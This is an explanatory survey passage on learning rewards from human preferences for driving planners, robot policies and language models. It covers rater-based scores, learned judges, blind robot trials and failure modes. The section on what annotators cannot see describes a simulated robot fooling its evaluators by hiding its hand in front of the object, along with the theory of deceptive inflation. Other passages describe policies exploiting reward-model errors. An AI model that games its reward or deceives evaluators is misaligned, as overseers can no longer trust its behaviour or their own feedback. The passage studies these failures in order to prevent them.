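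A good plan loses points if it is too far from every rated trajectory. Suppose the three rated trajectories wait behind a cyclist, pass her with room to spare and squeeze by. A policy that moves into the far lane early and leaves the cyclist her whole lane may be outside every tolerance, in which case it gets the minimum score of 4, the same as a plan that drives straight at her. Xu and colleagues show a case in which the rated trajectories either stay in the lane or change lanes, and the plan drives fast between them. That plan gets the minimum score and may well deserve it, but it would have scored the same even if raters had thought it excellent.

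How often this happens depends on how well three trajectories cover the sensible options, which the paper doesn't measure. Letting labellers choose from a deliberately varied set should help. A plan also can't score higher than the best-rated trajectory. At one crossing with a cable car, the best rating is 8, so even a perfect plan could score at most 8.

The minimum score of 4 limits how much a good plan is penalised for being unrated, but it also limits the penalty for dangerous plans. A plan that copies a trajectory rated 2 still receives 4. A developer who wants to know how often a planner does something terrible would have to look at the low-scoring scenes individually or ask people to rate those plans. Rating every new plan would avoid this problem, but Waymo would lose the main saving, which is that it pays for the ratings once and can use them to score any number of planners.

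### Training a planner on human judgements

A score that a program can calculate for any plan can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Poutine*, which scored highest of the methods that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, used the score this way. AutoVLA also used reinforcement learning, but its reward was higher the closer a trajectory stayed to the recorded path. Both are built on Qwen2.5, a pretrained model, and write out their reasoning in words before they output a trajectory. HMVLM also writes out its reasoning first, but it was trained without reinforcement learning.

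| Planner | Reward | Training data besides WOD-E2E | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Rater Feedback Score | CoVLA | 7.99 |
| HMVLM | None | None | 7.74 |
| AutoVLA | Distance from the recorded path | nuPlan and nuScenes | 7.56 |

Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to the reward. This is plausible, but in the table HMVLM beat AutoVLA by 0.18 without any reward, so other differences between the planners matter too. They learned from different datasets and produced the written reasoning in different ways. A clean test would train one planner twice and change only the reward.

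Training a planner on the score also makes the score a less independent measure of its driving. Poutine could have learned to stay within the tolerances around highly rated trajectories, which is mostly, but not entirely, the same as driving well. However, Waymo published ratings for only 479 segments, and Poutine, whose reward came from those ratings, still did best on test scenes whose ratings were private. This is some evidence that Poutine learned more from the training than which trajectories were rated highly in particular scenes.

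Other driving papers use the vocabulary of human feedback for something quite different. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present a method called TrajHF that adapts a planner to a driving style, for example an aggressive one. They first define the goal in terms of trajectories that people have ranked. The reward that trains the planner is then

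R = −(w₁ × average position error + w₂ × final position error)

where both errors are relative to a recorded trajectory in the desired style. For each scene the planner produces several trajectories, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A second loss keeps the planner close to how it drove before this training, so that it doesn't lose its general skills.

TrajHF's reward is a sensible way to imitate a driving style, but its formula uses no rankings. It also has the same weakness as any distance measure, since an aggressive driver might have taken a different gap from the one in the recording. TrajHF's score of 93.95 on an earlier version of NAVSIM's rules is high, but those rules don't measure whether anyone likes the style.

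Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, produce preference labels without annotators. Their program generates many plans for a scene and keeps the quarter closest to the human path. It then combines that closeness with NAVSIM's rule scores, and labels plans above one threshold "desirable" and plans below another "undesirable". A planner trained on these labels learns the researchers' weighting of rules and imitation. The program would probably discard the far-lane pass as too far from the human path, however good it was.

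By contrast, people supplied the choices in TrafficRLHF, a method for making simulated traffic more realistic. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) simulated five continuations of each of 500 recorded scenes and asked people to pick the most realistic or say that none was realistic. If they said none was, the real recording counted as the winner. Adjusting the simulator with a reward model trained on these choices cut the share of vehicles that crashed or left the road from 27% to 5% in the main test.

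The annotators judged realism, which is the right criterion for a simulator. Their answers shouldn't be reused to train a car, because real traffic includes tailgating and late braking. People can find these manoeuvres entirely realistic even if they wouldn't want to ride in a car that performs them.

### Training a model to judge

The ratings in WOD-E2E apply only to the scenes that people rated. A model that had learned to judge driving could score plans in any scene. DriveCritic, from researchers at NVIDIA and two universities, is an attempt to build such a model. It consists of a dataset of trajectory pairs and a vision-language model that picks the better trajectory in each pair.

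Song and colleagues built 5,730 pairs from scenes in which NAVSIM's rules marked the human driver down. In each pair, one trajectory is the human driver's and the other comes from a fixed library. The pairs cover two kinds of conflict:

- **Lane keeping against progress.** In most of these pairs the human driver left the centre of the lane and kept moving, while the alternative stayed in the lane and fell behind. Some pairs reverse the roles, so that a model can't succeed by always choosing the car that leaves its lane.
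- **Progress alone.** The human driver made little progress and the alternative made clearly more. All the other rule scores are perfect for both.

In the 1,166 test pairs, the annotator preferred the human path in 608 of 663 conflicts over lane keeping (91.7%) and in 304 of 503 conflicts over progress (60.4%). The lane-keeping result supports the complaint about rigid rules, since drivers who leave the centre of a lane usually have a reason. In about 40% of the cases where the driver held back, however, the annotator preferred the faster alternative, which is a reason not to treat the human driver as the standard. This appears to conflict with the finding by Basu and colleagues that people seem to want a car to drive more timidly than they do, but an observer looking at a map may be less cautious than a passenger.

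One person, the paper's main author, labelled all these test pairs and discarded those that were too ambiguous to judge. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between annotators. The percentages therefore reflect one expert's preferences in scenes chosen to be contentious.

No person labelled the 4,564 training pairs. The researchers assumed that the human path wins every conflict over lane keeping, and had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, label the conflicts over progress. With instructions distilled from the annotator's guideline, GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 82% of verified test pairs. If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, about 8% of the lane-keeping labels and 18% of the progress labels are wrong, or roughly one label in eight overall.

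The table shows how often each method agreed with the annotator on the test pairs.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| GPT-5, with a general instruction to judge the driving | 55.2% |
| A smaller image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the human path | 78.2% |

The last row is calculated from the annotator's choices, 912 out of 1,166, and isn't in the paper. DriveCritic can still be useful, because it isn't told which path is the human one, and a planner under test has no human path among its candidates. But more than half of the training labels favour the human path, so the model may have learned to recognise trajectories that look human, which would produce much the same result as learning when it is right to leave the lane. The low score for EPDMS also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers looked for scenes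 in which its rules were likely to be wrong. DriveCritic's answers were fairly stable, staying the same in 82% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories.

### Asking whether the driving is reasonable

A model that only compares pairs can't show whether either plan is acceptable. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore asked annotators to judge, yes or no, whether recorded driving followed reasonable practice in the circumstances, and to explain their answer briefly. The recordings came from 10,732 segments in which human drivers had scored badly on the rules, cut into 33,577 two-second clips. The annotators considered the driving unreasonable in 15.3% of the clips.

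DriveJudge keeps NAVSIM's rules but lets a vision-language model decide which of them apply:

score = Σ g w s / Σ g w

Here s is a rule's score, w is its weight, and g is 1 if the model marks the rule as relevant and 0 if it doesn't. (In the full version, the main safety scores multiply the total, as in EPDMS.) Suppose the wide pass of the cyclist scores 0 for lane keeping and 1 for both progress and time to collision. With equal weights, the score is 0.67. If the model marks lane keeping as irrelevant when overtaking a cyclist, the score is 1. Measurement, which vision-language models do poorly, is still left to the rules, and a developer can see which rules the model excluded.

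The training labels for g come from the yes-or-no answers. If people called a clip reasonable and a rule gave it a low score, the researchers concluded that the rule didn't apply there. On 1,083 test clips, the larger version of DriveJudge gave a reasonable clip a higher score than an unreasonable one 79% of the time. EPDMS did so 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The clips came from drives that the rules had marked down, so this test is harder for EPDMS than ordinary traffic would be.

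Learning to judge whether driving is reasonable prepared DriveJudge poorly for choosing between two plans. After training on the yes-or-no answers alone, its smaller version agreed with only 59% of the preferences in DriveCritic's test pairs, barely more than EPDMS. Further training on DriveCritic's training pairs, which no person had labelled, raised this to 81%. The larger version reached 83%, compared with 76% for DriveCritic.

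The two papers disagree about how the test pairs were labelled. Sun and colleagues write that GPT-4 annotated the pairs and people verified them, whereas DriveCritic, by Song and colleagues, says that its main author labelled them all. The DriveCritic account is probably correct because it is first-hand and more detailed, although two of the researchers worked on both papers.

Sun and colleagues also removed test pairs that they considered ambiguous, such as a car that creeps forward against one that stands still. This cut the test from 1,166 pairs to 862. They report that ranking paths by their distance from the human path agreed with 70.53% of the remaining labels. This measure always ranks the human path first, so the human path was preferred in 608 of the 862 pairs. In the original test it was preferred in 912. If the labels stayed the same, the annotator had preferred the human path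 in all 304 discarded pairs, and 304 is exactly the number of progress conflicts that the human path had won.

The match suggests that the filter removed every case in which a cautious driver beat a faster plan. The results for EPDMS, which favours the faster path in those conflicts, fit this explanation. It got about 483 pairs right before the filtering and about 487 after, so it must have been wrong about nearly all the discarded pairs. Sun and colleagues describe a manual search for ambiguity and mention no such pattern. If the explanation is right, a model could now answer all the remaining progress conflicts correctly by always choosing the faster path, and the test no longer measures whether a model can tell when to hold back.

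The choice between EPDMS and DriveJudge has made little difference to how planners rank so far. Sun and colleagues scored eight existing planners with both. DriveJudge gave all of them higher scores, from 0.88 to 0.92 instead of 0.82 to 0.87, but only the third and fourth planners swapped places. This is understandable because both measures use the same underlying rules, and ordinary test scenes contain fewer conflicts between those rules. A team choosing between these planners would therefore have made nearly the same choice without the human labels.

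### Ranking robots by blind trials

General-purpose robot policies are also hard to test because nobody can list all the tasks they should be able to do. Laboratories usually fix a small set of tasks and try to recreate the same lighting, camera angles and object positions for every policy. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) drops these requirements and lets people at different laboratories test policies on whatever tasks they like. It is modelled on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots.

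A trial works as follows:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator access to them without revealing which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene in front of the robot and writes an instruction.
3. The robot attempts the task with the first policy. The evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible, and the robot tries again with the second.
4. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, says which policy was better, and explains why in a sentence or two.

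Conditions have to match only within each pair. The next evaluator can use a different room, objects and instruction, which would make a table of success rates unreliable but does little harm to pairwise comparisons. Before a new policy enters the pool, a trained operator tries it out, ready to stop the robot if it might damage something.

Evaluators at seven universities made 612 such comparisons of seven policies, all on the same type of robot arm. The simplest way to turn these into a ranking is to fit one ability score per policy with the Bradley–Terry model. But if both policies can pick up a cup every time, preferring one of them reveals little about their abilities, and a policy may be good at drawers and bad at cloth. Atreya and colleagues therefore let the program sort the comparisons into a few types of task and fit

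P(A beats B) = Σ ν × logistic(a − τ) × [1 − logistic(b − τ)]

The sum runs over the types of task. For each type, ν is its share of all comparisons, τ is its difficulty, and a and b are the abilities of the two policies, including any special strength or weakness at that type. Each term is like the probability that policy A succeeds at the task and policy B fails. If a is 1 and b is 0, this probability is 39% for a task of difficulty 0.5, but only 5% for a very easy task of difficulty −3, which both would nearly always complete. The program works out the difficulties and the types from the preferences alone, so nobody has to label the tasks.

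To test RoboArena's ranking, the researchers built a more reliable reference ranking. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 attempts, and the researchers ranked the policies by average progress score. The conventional method used 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. RoboArena's ranking agreed with the reference more closely than the conventional one did, and the version that models task difficulty did better than plain Bradley–Terry. About 100 comparisons, or 200 attempts, were enough for a good ranking, while the conventional test needs 308 attempts for seven policies.

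The comparison favours RoboArena somewhat, because its reference ranking comes from the same scenes, instructions and evaluators as the comparisons under test. Anything unusual about those tasks affects both, whereas the conventional test used other tasks. A fairer reference would come from tasks that neither method had used. With only seven policies, a few changes in rank can also alter the correlation a lot. Still, the main argument doesn't depend on the exact figures, because 17 tasks are a small sample of what a general-purpose robot might have to do, much smaller than several hundred instructions from seven laboratories.

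The progress scores reproduced the reference nearly as well as the preferences did, which is unsurprising because the reference itself consists of progress scores. But the evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score and still clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or with less hesitation. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

Giving evaluators this freedom varies the trials but makes it hard to diagnose why a policy fails. A controlled test that changes only the camera position, for example, is a better way to find out whether moving the camera causes failures. Evaluators also decide for themselves what counts as better, so one may reward speed and another a gentle grip, and the ranking weights each evaluator's standards by the number of trials they perform. Blinding prevents them from deliberately favouring their own laboratory's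 policy, unless they recognise its movements. It doesn't stop someone from answering at random or trying to distort the results, and Atreya and colleagues haven't tested how many such evaluators it would take to make the ranking unreliable.

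## How rewards learned from preferences fail

When people mark down a trained policy, the reward model behind it may be at fault, even if it predicts nearly all of their earlier comparisons. It may have learned the wrong feature, or the annotators may not have been able to see what mattered. The policy may have reached states that nobody compared, or the clips may have contained no dangerous events. (A learner can also assume the wrong model of how people choose, for example partial return when they judge by regret.)

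### A feature that only accompanies good behaviour

Like the linear model with the cyclist's gap and the lane offset, a neural network can mix up inputs that rise and fall together. Relying on something that accompanies good behaviour in the data but doesn't make it good is called *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A program trained on it can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

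Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for this problem in three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they took an expert policy, replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones, and recorded 324 runs. A scripted teacher compared every pair of runs without error, giving 52,326 preferences. They fitted a reward network to these preferences and trained a policy on the learned reward.

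| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, fast rotation happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave it a small positive weight. The arm never spun very fast in the recordings, but a policy can increase the speed until rotation contributes more to the reward than everything else, even with a small weight.

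The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. The true reward includes a penalty on the distance |d|, where d is the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front and negative behind. Almost all recorded runs approached from the front, where d and |d| are equal, so the network could fit the preference answers with a penalty on d alone. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, d is −20, so this penalty becomes a bonus.

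More comparisons of the same kind only partly solved the problem. The feeding robot's success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but the scratching robot's never got above about 1%. When the teacher made random mistakes on close pairs, the policies did far worse than with a perfect teacher, even though the reward network predicted new answers at least as well. In one version of this test, only about 3% of the teacher's answers were wrong.

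Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results on the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the network had only misjudged how it mattered. Removing inputs also requires someone to know which ones are irrelevant, and a camera image has no separate features to delete. An extra input stating whether the robot had just performed a correct scratch helped with scratching, but this is close to giving the network the answer.

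The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons that separate the two explanations, for example by including runs in which the spoon goes behind the head. Tien and colleagues recommend better coverage but explored it only in a preliminary way. Before the robot acts on the confusion, a developer must suspect it or a method for choosing queries must select comparisons that test for it.

### What the annotator cannot see

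In 2017, OpenAI reported that a simulated robot had learned to fool its evaluators. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. They reported that this solved the problem but gave no figures.

The robot didn't need to intend to deceive. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, and an annotator who sees the hand covering the object is 90% sure that it is a grasp. Suppose also that a real attempt to grasp the object succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise visibly fails.

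| Behaviour | True average value | Average value as the annotator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| Hand in front of the object | 0 | 0.9 |

Training on the rater's answers favours the false grasp, because it always produces the convincing view, while a real attempt does so only 70% of the time. Even if she were only 50% sure that the convincing view showed a real grasp, the real attempt would be valued at 0.35 and the false grasp at 0.5. Asking her more questions wouldn't correct these values, only measure them more precisely.

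Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general theory of such cases. A person sees observations o instead of the full trajectory and has a belief B(trajectory | o) about what happened. She then judges each clip by its expected return under that belief:

G_obs = Σ B(trajectory | o) × return of the trajectory

The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with G_obs in place of the true return. If each state always produces the same observation, as the theory assumes, a standard learning algorithm with unlimited answers recovers G_obs up to a constant. The policy with the highest expected return under the learned reward is then the one that looks best to the evaluator.

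Lang and colleagues prove that if such a policy isn't the best one, it must have at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* means the annotator overestimates the policy more than she would overestimate the best policy, as with the false grasp. *Overjustification* means the policy gives up real value to make a better impression. For example, a robot that has grasped a cup might turn it towards the camera, which raises the annotator's confidence from 90% to 100% but takes extra time. The time penalty is 0.05, so the apparent value rises from 0.9 to 0.95 while the true value falls from 1 to 0.95.

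Lang and colleagues show that knowing the annotator's belief is enough to recover the true return in some settings, but that in others the return remains ambiguous, which can lead to very bad policies. In the grasping example, a learner that knows the annotator's belief can infer from her answers only that 0.9 × (value of a real grasp) + 0.1 × (value of a false one) = 0.9, which is one equation with two unknowns. She could value the real grasp at 1 and the false one at 0, or both at 0.9. Modelling the belief improved the results in Lang and colleagues' small experiments, but they assume that the belief is known, which it rarely is. For most robots, a second camera or a contact sensor is probably the better remedy, since it removes the ambiguity for the annotator as well.

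The reward model can also lack information that the annotator has. In another test of the feeding robot, Tien and colleagues hid the data about the food from the reward model, although the preference labels still depended on it. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, against 97% when the reward model had the data. A policy with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time when it was trained on the true reward. The robot could therefore feed a person without the food data, but the reward model needed that data to learn the task. A developer might solve this by training the reward model with data from extra sensors that the finished robot won't have.

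### States that no comparison covered

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy for the Atari game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It then played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves without end. The early clips apparently contained enough information to learn that missing the ball is bad, but not enough to learn the rest of the game. A scripted teacher made the comparisons, so human error did not cause the failure.

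A little arithmetic shows why a small error on the data doesn't prevent this. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except in one kind of state, where its reward is 10 points too high, and that this state makes up one in 10,000 steps of the data. Its average error on the data is 0.001 points per step. A policy that finds the state and stays there collects 10 undeserved points at every step. In general,

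average error on the policy's steps ≤ C × average error on the data

where C is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often the data contain it. Here C is 10,000. If the policy visits a state that the data don't contain at all, C is infinite and a low error on the data guarantees nothing. Reinforcement learning makes a large C likely, because it searches for the states with the highest predicted reward, and those include the states where the prediction is too high.

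Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true reward using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two of them are equivalent. On the training data, a larger reward network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.21 against 0.23). On the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning, the larger network was further away (0.71 against 0.60), so a developer who had only the training data would have picked the worse network.

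Penalising the policy for straying from the training data might help. When Tien and colleagues added such a penalty, the policy learned to exploit it too and did even worse. They suspect that other versions of the penalty could work, and STAR's more cautious value estimates helped on simulated tasks.

The longest-used remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, as the 2017 algorithm does. Annotators who see the spinning arm can reject it, and the next version of the reward model will score it lower. But annotators have to be available throughout training, and the robot has to perform the bad behaviour before anyone can reject it, which is harmless in Pong but can be dangerous with a physical robot or car.

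### Dangerous events that rarely occur

If an event occurs in 0.03% of segments, about as rarely as those in Waymo's dataset, 1,000 random comparisons of two segments each would contain 0.6 examples on average, with a 55% chance of containing none. A developer would need about 5,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. Collecting 100 examples would take about 167,000 comparisons, or 185 hours of judging at four seconds each.

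The few examples of a rare event also contribute little to the training loss, so a reward model can fit them poorly and still predict nearly every annotator's answer. A program that chooses informative pairs can help if the recordings contain the event. If they don't, somebody has to produce it, which may be unsafe. Driving a car at a cyclist to record a clip for annotators to reject would endanger the cyclist, and an exoskeleton wearer can't safely fall twice to compare the falls.

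One way around this is to make the clips inside a *learned simulator*, or *world model*. This is a network trained on recordings of a real machine to predict what its camera will show after each action. An earlier method, ReQueST, generated clips this way and asked people to label them. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, add preferences and reasons in a method called DROPJ. They tested it on a car-racing video game, which stood in for the real world:

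1. The researchers recorded 600 drives in the game, mostly careful but with some deliberate mistakes, and trained the world model on them.
2. A person drove inside the world model with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds, and left the road on purpose in some of them.
3. The program cut these drives into short clips and showed them in random pairs. The person first said whether each clip was safe. Only if both were safe did she say which she preferred.
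4. The program fitted a reward model to the answers. The car then drove in the actual game by predicting the results of many possible action sequences, choosing the one with the highest predicted return and carrying out its first few actions.

The answers about safety change the labels in the Bradley–Terry loss. If one clip is safe and the other isn't, the safe clip gets a label of 1, but if both are safe, the preferred clip gets 0.75. As with label smoothing, the loss for an ordinary preference is then lowest at a finite difference in returns, here 1.1, while the loss for a safety preference keeps falling as the difference grows. The reward model therefore learns to separate safe from unsafe clips more strongly than fast from slow ones. Kazantzidis and colleagues prove that the loss pushes harder on safety answers. They present this as a proof that the learned reward puts safety first, but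 it doesn't guarantee that the finished car is safe.

In ten test drives after 500 queries, the car spent significantly less time on the grass with DROPJ than with preferences alone (p = 0.004) or with preferences that allowed ties (p = 0.02). With DROPJ, it slowed down for bends and scored lower for progress than with ties. Preferences without reasons were not clearly safer than simple labels such as "good" and "unsafe". Asking about safety added less than a second to each answer, so it appears to be an improvement that requires little extra effort.

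The basic version treats two unsafe clips as equally bad, so it can't teach a car to choose a scrape over a crash. A later version lets the person comparing the clips name the most serious problem: another car, a pothole or the grass. Lowering the weight on one hazard sometimes made the car hit another more often, because collisions pushed it into potholes.

### Errors that the learned simulator adds

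A world model's mistakes are harder to notice than missing data because they appear as video. Some clips contained objects or movements that made no sense, and annotators could skip these. When two people were given the same 600 queries, both skipped 172, for reasons that included such errors and cases that were hard to judge. Annotators can miss subtler errors. If the world model wrongly shows a car taking an icy bend safely at full speed, an annotator may correctly prefer that clip, and the real car may then learn to take such bends too fast and skid.

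The method worked surprisingly well with a poor simulator. When the world model was trained on 25 drives instead of 600, it could barely reproduce a bend, but the car still mostly stayed on the road. With 10 drives, the car could hardly steer. The method also worked when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass in the test drives, but it did much worse when they changed both. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger, which would be another case of causal confusion.

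Mistakes in the safety answers did more harm than other mistakes. The car still kept to the road when 60% of the preferences between two safe clips were changed at random, but its driving collapsed when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. People made fewer mistakes than that, since the two annotators disagreed on only 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip that both of them answered, compared with 23% of the pairs of safe clips.

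A learned simulator still needs recordings of dangerous situations. The 600 drives had to include time on the grass so that the world model could learn how grass affects a car. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest staging mild versions of accidents, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups. This is reasonable for a dropped cup but less convincing for a child running into the road, where the world model would have to predict how the child and the driver react. Nobody has yet tried DROPJ on a physical robot.

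### Checking a reward model before use

Developers usually check a reward model by its *held-out accuracy*, the share of comparisons kept out of training that it predicts correctly. The reward models for the three robots that failed at reaching, feeding and scratching all did well on this test. The test is still worth running, because a reward model that can't predict new comparisons is unlikely to train a good policy.

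Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking. It is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

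For example, a person ranks a safe drive first, a parked car second and a crash third. The first row of the table takes its returns from an example by Muslimani and colleagues. The second reward function has no penalty for crashing, and the third also gives points for the distance covered before the crash.

| Safe drive | Parked | Crash | P | Q | X | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −50 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 / √(3 × 3) = 1 |
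| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 / √(3 × 3) = 0.33 |

Even the first reward function has a serious fault, which can't be seen from the three trajectories alone. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked, but the penalty for a crash would have to exceed 90 for the reward function to agree with them. The coefficient can include such mixtures of outcomes. Adding this one gives six pairs, of which five agree, so the coefficient falls to 4/6 = 0.67.

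The coefficient can be computed without the true reward. Rescaling the reward or adding potential shaping doesn't change it, provided all the trajectories start from the same states. But if there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the reaching robot's reward model, with an accuracy of 96.6%, would have scored 0.93 on the same pairs. The coefficient is therefore only as informative as the trajectories used to compute it.

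The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient seems to help people who write rewards by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw the trajectories' returns, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). With so few people, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

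Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. The resulting loss levels off when a prediction is badly wrong, so one accidental answer affects training less than it does under cross-entropy. On the simulated Hopper, with several thousand comparisons from each human annotator, policies reached an average score of 1,011 with this loss, 991 with cross-entropy and 2,540 with the true reward. Some of the gap to the true reward may exist because annotators wanted something other than what the benchmark rewards, but better agreement with their answers wasn't enough to close it.

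A reward model can be highly accurate on test pairs and still produce a poor policy, partly because the pairs are often easy. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, many pairs compared a nearly expert run with a nearly random one, which a model can tell apart for the wrong reasons. The test pairs also come from the same source as the training pairs, so they contain few of the states that a policy will learn to reach. If a misjudged state makes up one in 10,000 steps and clips last 15 steps, it appears in at most 0.3% of pairs. A model that gets all of those pairs wrong can still be 99.7% accurate.

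The most reliable way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it, preferably in a simulator, and watch what the policy does. This takes a lot of computing, and a developer who keeps adjusting the reward until one learning algorithm behaves well may end up with a reward that works only for that algorithm. If the policy is bad, comparing the reward model's score for it with the score for a run that people agree is good, such as a demonstration, can help find the cause.

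Tien and colleagues ran this check on the simulated Half-Cheetah. Trained on 780 comparisons, the reward model scored its own slow policy at 1,608 and a much faster expert at 1,101, so the reward was wrong. Trained on 52,326 comparisons, it scored the policy at 191 and the expert at 816. The policy was still slow, but the reward model ranked the two correctly, so the fault lay in the reinforcement learning. New comparisons would help in the first case, especially between the bad policy's runs and the expert's. In the second case, the reward can stay as it is, and the policy needs longer training or different training settings.

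## Differences from reward modelling for language models

Chatbot developers train reward models in much the same way as robot researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did it for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. People ranked several answers to the same prompt, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained the policy on the learned reward. If y⁺ is the preferred answer to a prompt x and y⁻ is the rejected one, the loss is

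loss = −log logistic( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the score of a whole answer in place of a partial return. As before, adding a constant to every score does not change the loss, so the researchers shifted the scores to give human-written answers an average of 0.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) recommended reward modelling for almost any task that people can judge more easily than they can perform. People judge the outcomes, and the learning algorithm has to find out which actions led to them. Finding this out is harder for a robot than for a language model, and most other conditions differ too.

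| | Language model | Robot or car |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward scores | Usually one finished answer | Usually every time step |
| Effect of an action | Adds a known piece of text | Depends on physics and other people |
| A second option | Another sample from the same prompt | Another run after a reset, or a simulation |
| Starting policy | Pretrained on text | Random at first, now often pretrained on demonstrations |
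| Human labels per project | Tens of thousands to over a million | Dozens to tens of thousands |
| Time to judge a pair | Often minutes | Seconds to minutes |
| Reuse of labels | Across many prompts and models | Across robots for task success, less so for style |
| Result of a wrong reward | A bad answer that scores well | A bad movement, possibly with damage |

### One answer or many steps

InstructGPT's training gave each answer one reward and, like direct preference optimisation, treated it as a single action. An answer can also be seen as many steps, because a language model generates one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that answers in the comparisons Meta collected for its chatbot averaged 234 tokens. That is more steps than the hundred actions in ten seconds of overtaking a cyclist.

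The number of steps therefore matters less than how predictable the result of each step is. When a language model chooses a token, the next state is the old text with that token added, but when a robot closes its gripper on a cup, the next state depends on friction, the cup's weight and how the cup was standing. The same action can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so the learner needs more runs to judge whether the action was good.

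Robots can also learn from one score per run. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses robot training with GRPO, an algorithm that became popular for language models. The robot attempts the same task several times, and GRPO rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the robot learns nothing from them. *SRPO* therefore gives failed attempts partial credit for progress, using the successful attempts in the same batch as a guide. Comparing short clips is another way to find the good parts of a failed run.

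### The price of a second option

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a second 234-token answer costs about a quarter of a cent, so researchers can sample many answers per prompt. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 600,000 in total. A robot that takes 20 seconds per attempt would have to run continuously for 139 days to produce as many trajectories, even if resets took no time.

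When annotators compare two answers from a language model, both answers start from exactly the same prompt. In robotics, a person who resets the scene between trajectories may leave a cup two centimetres further away, and the annotator's choice then partly reflects where the cup was.

A chatbot can write ten answers and show the user only the best, but a robot can't carry out ten grasps and keep the best one, so it has to predict the results before it moves. Driving tests based on recordings are closer to text in this respect. Waymo's motion-prediction model could generate up to 64 trajectories for a scene without a car driving any of them, although the raters were then judging predictions.

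### The penalty for leaving the pretrained model

Preference training for a chatbot starts from a model that already writes fluent text. The learned reward is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

reward used in training = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

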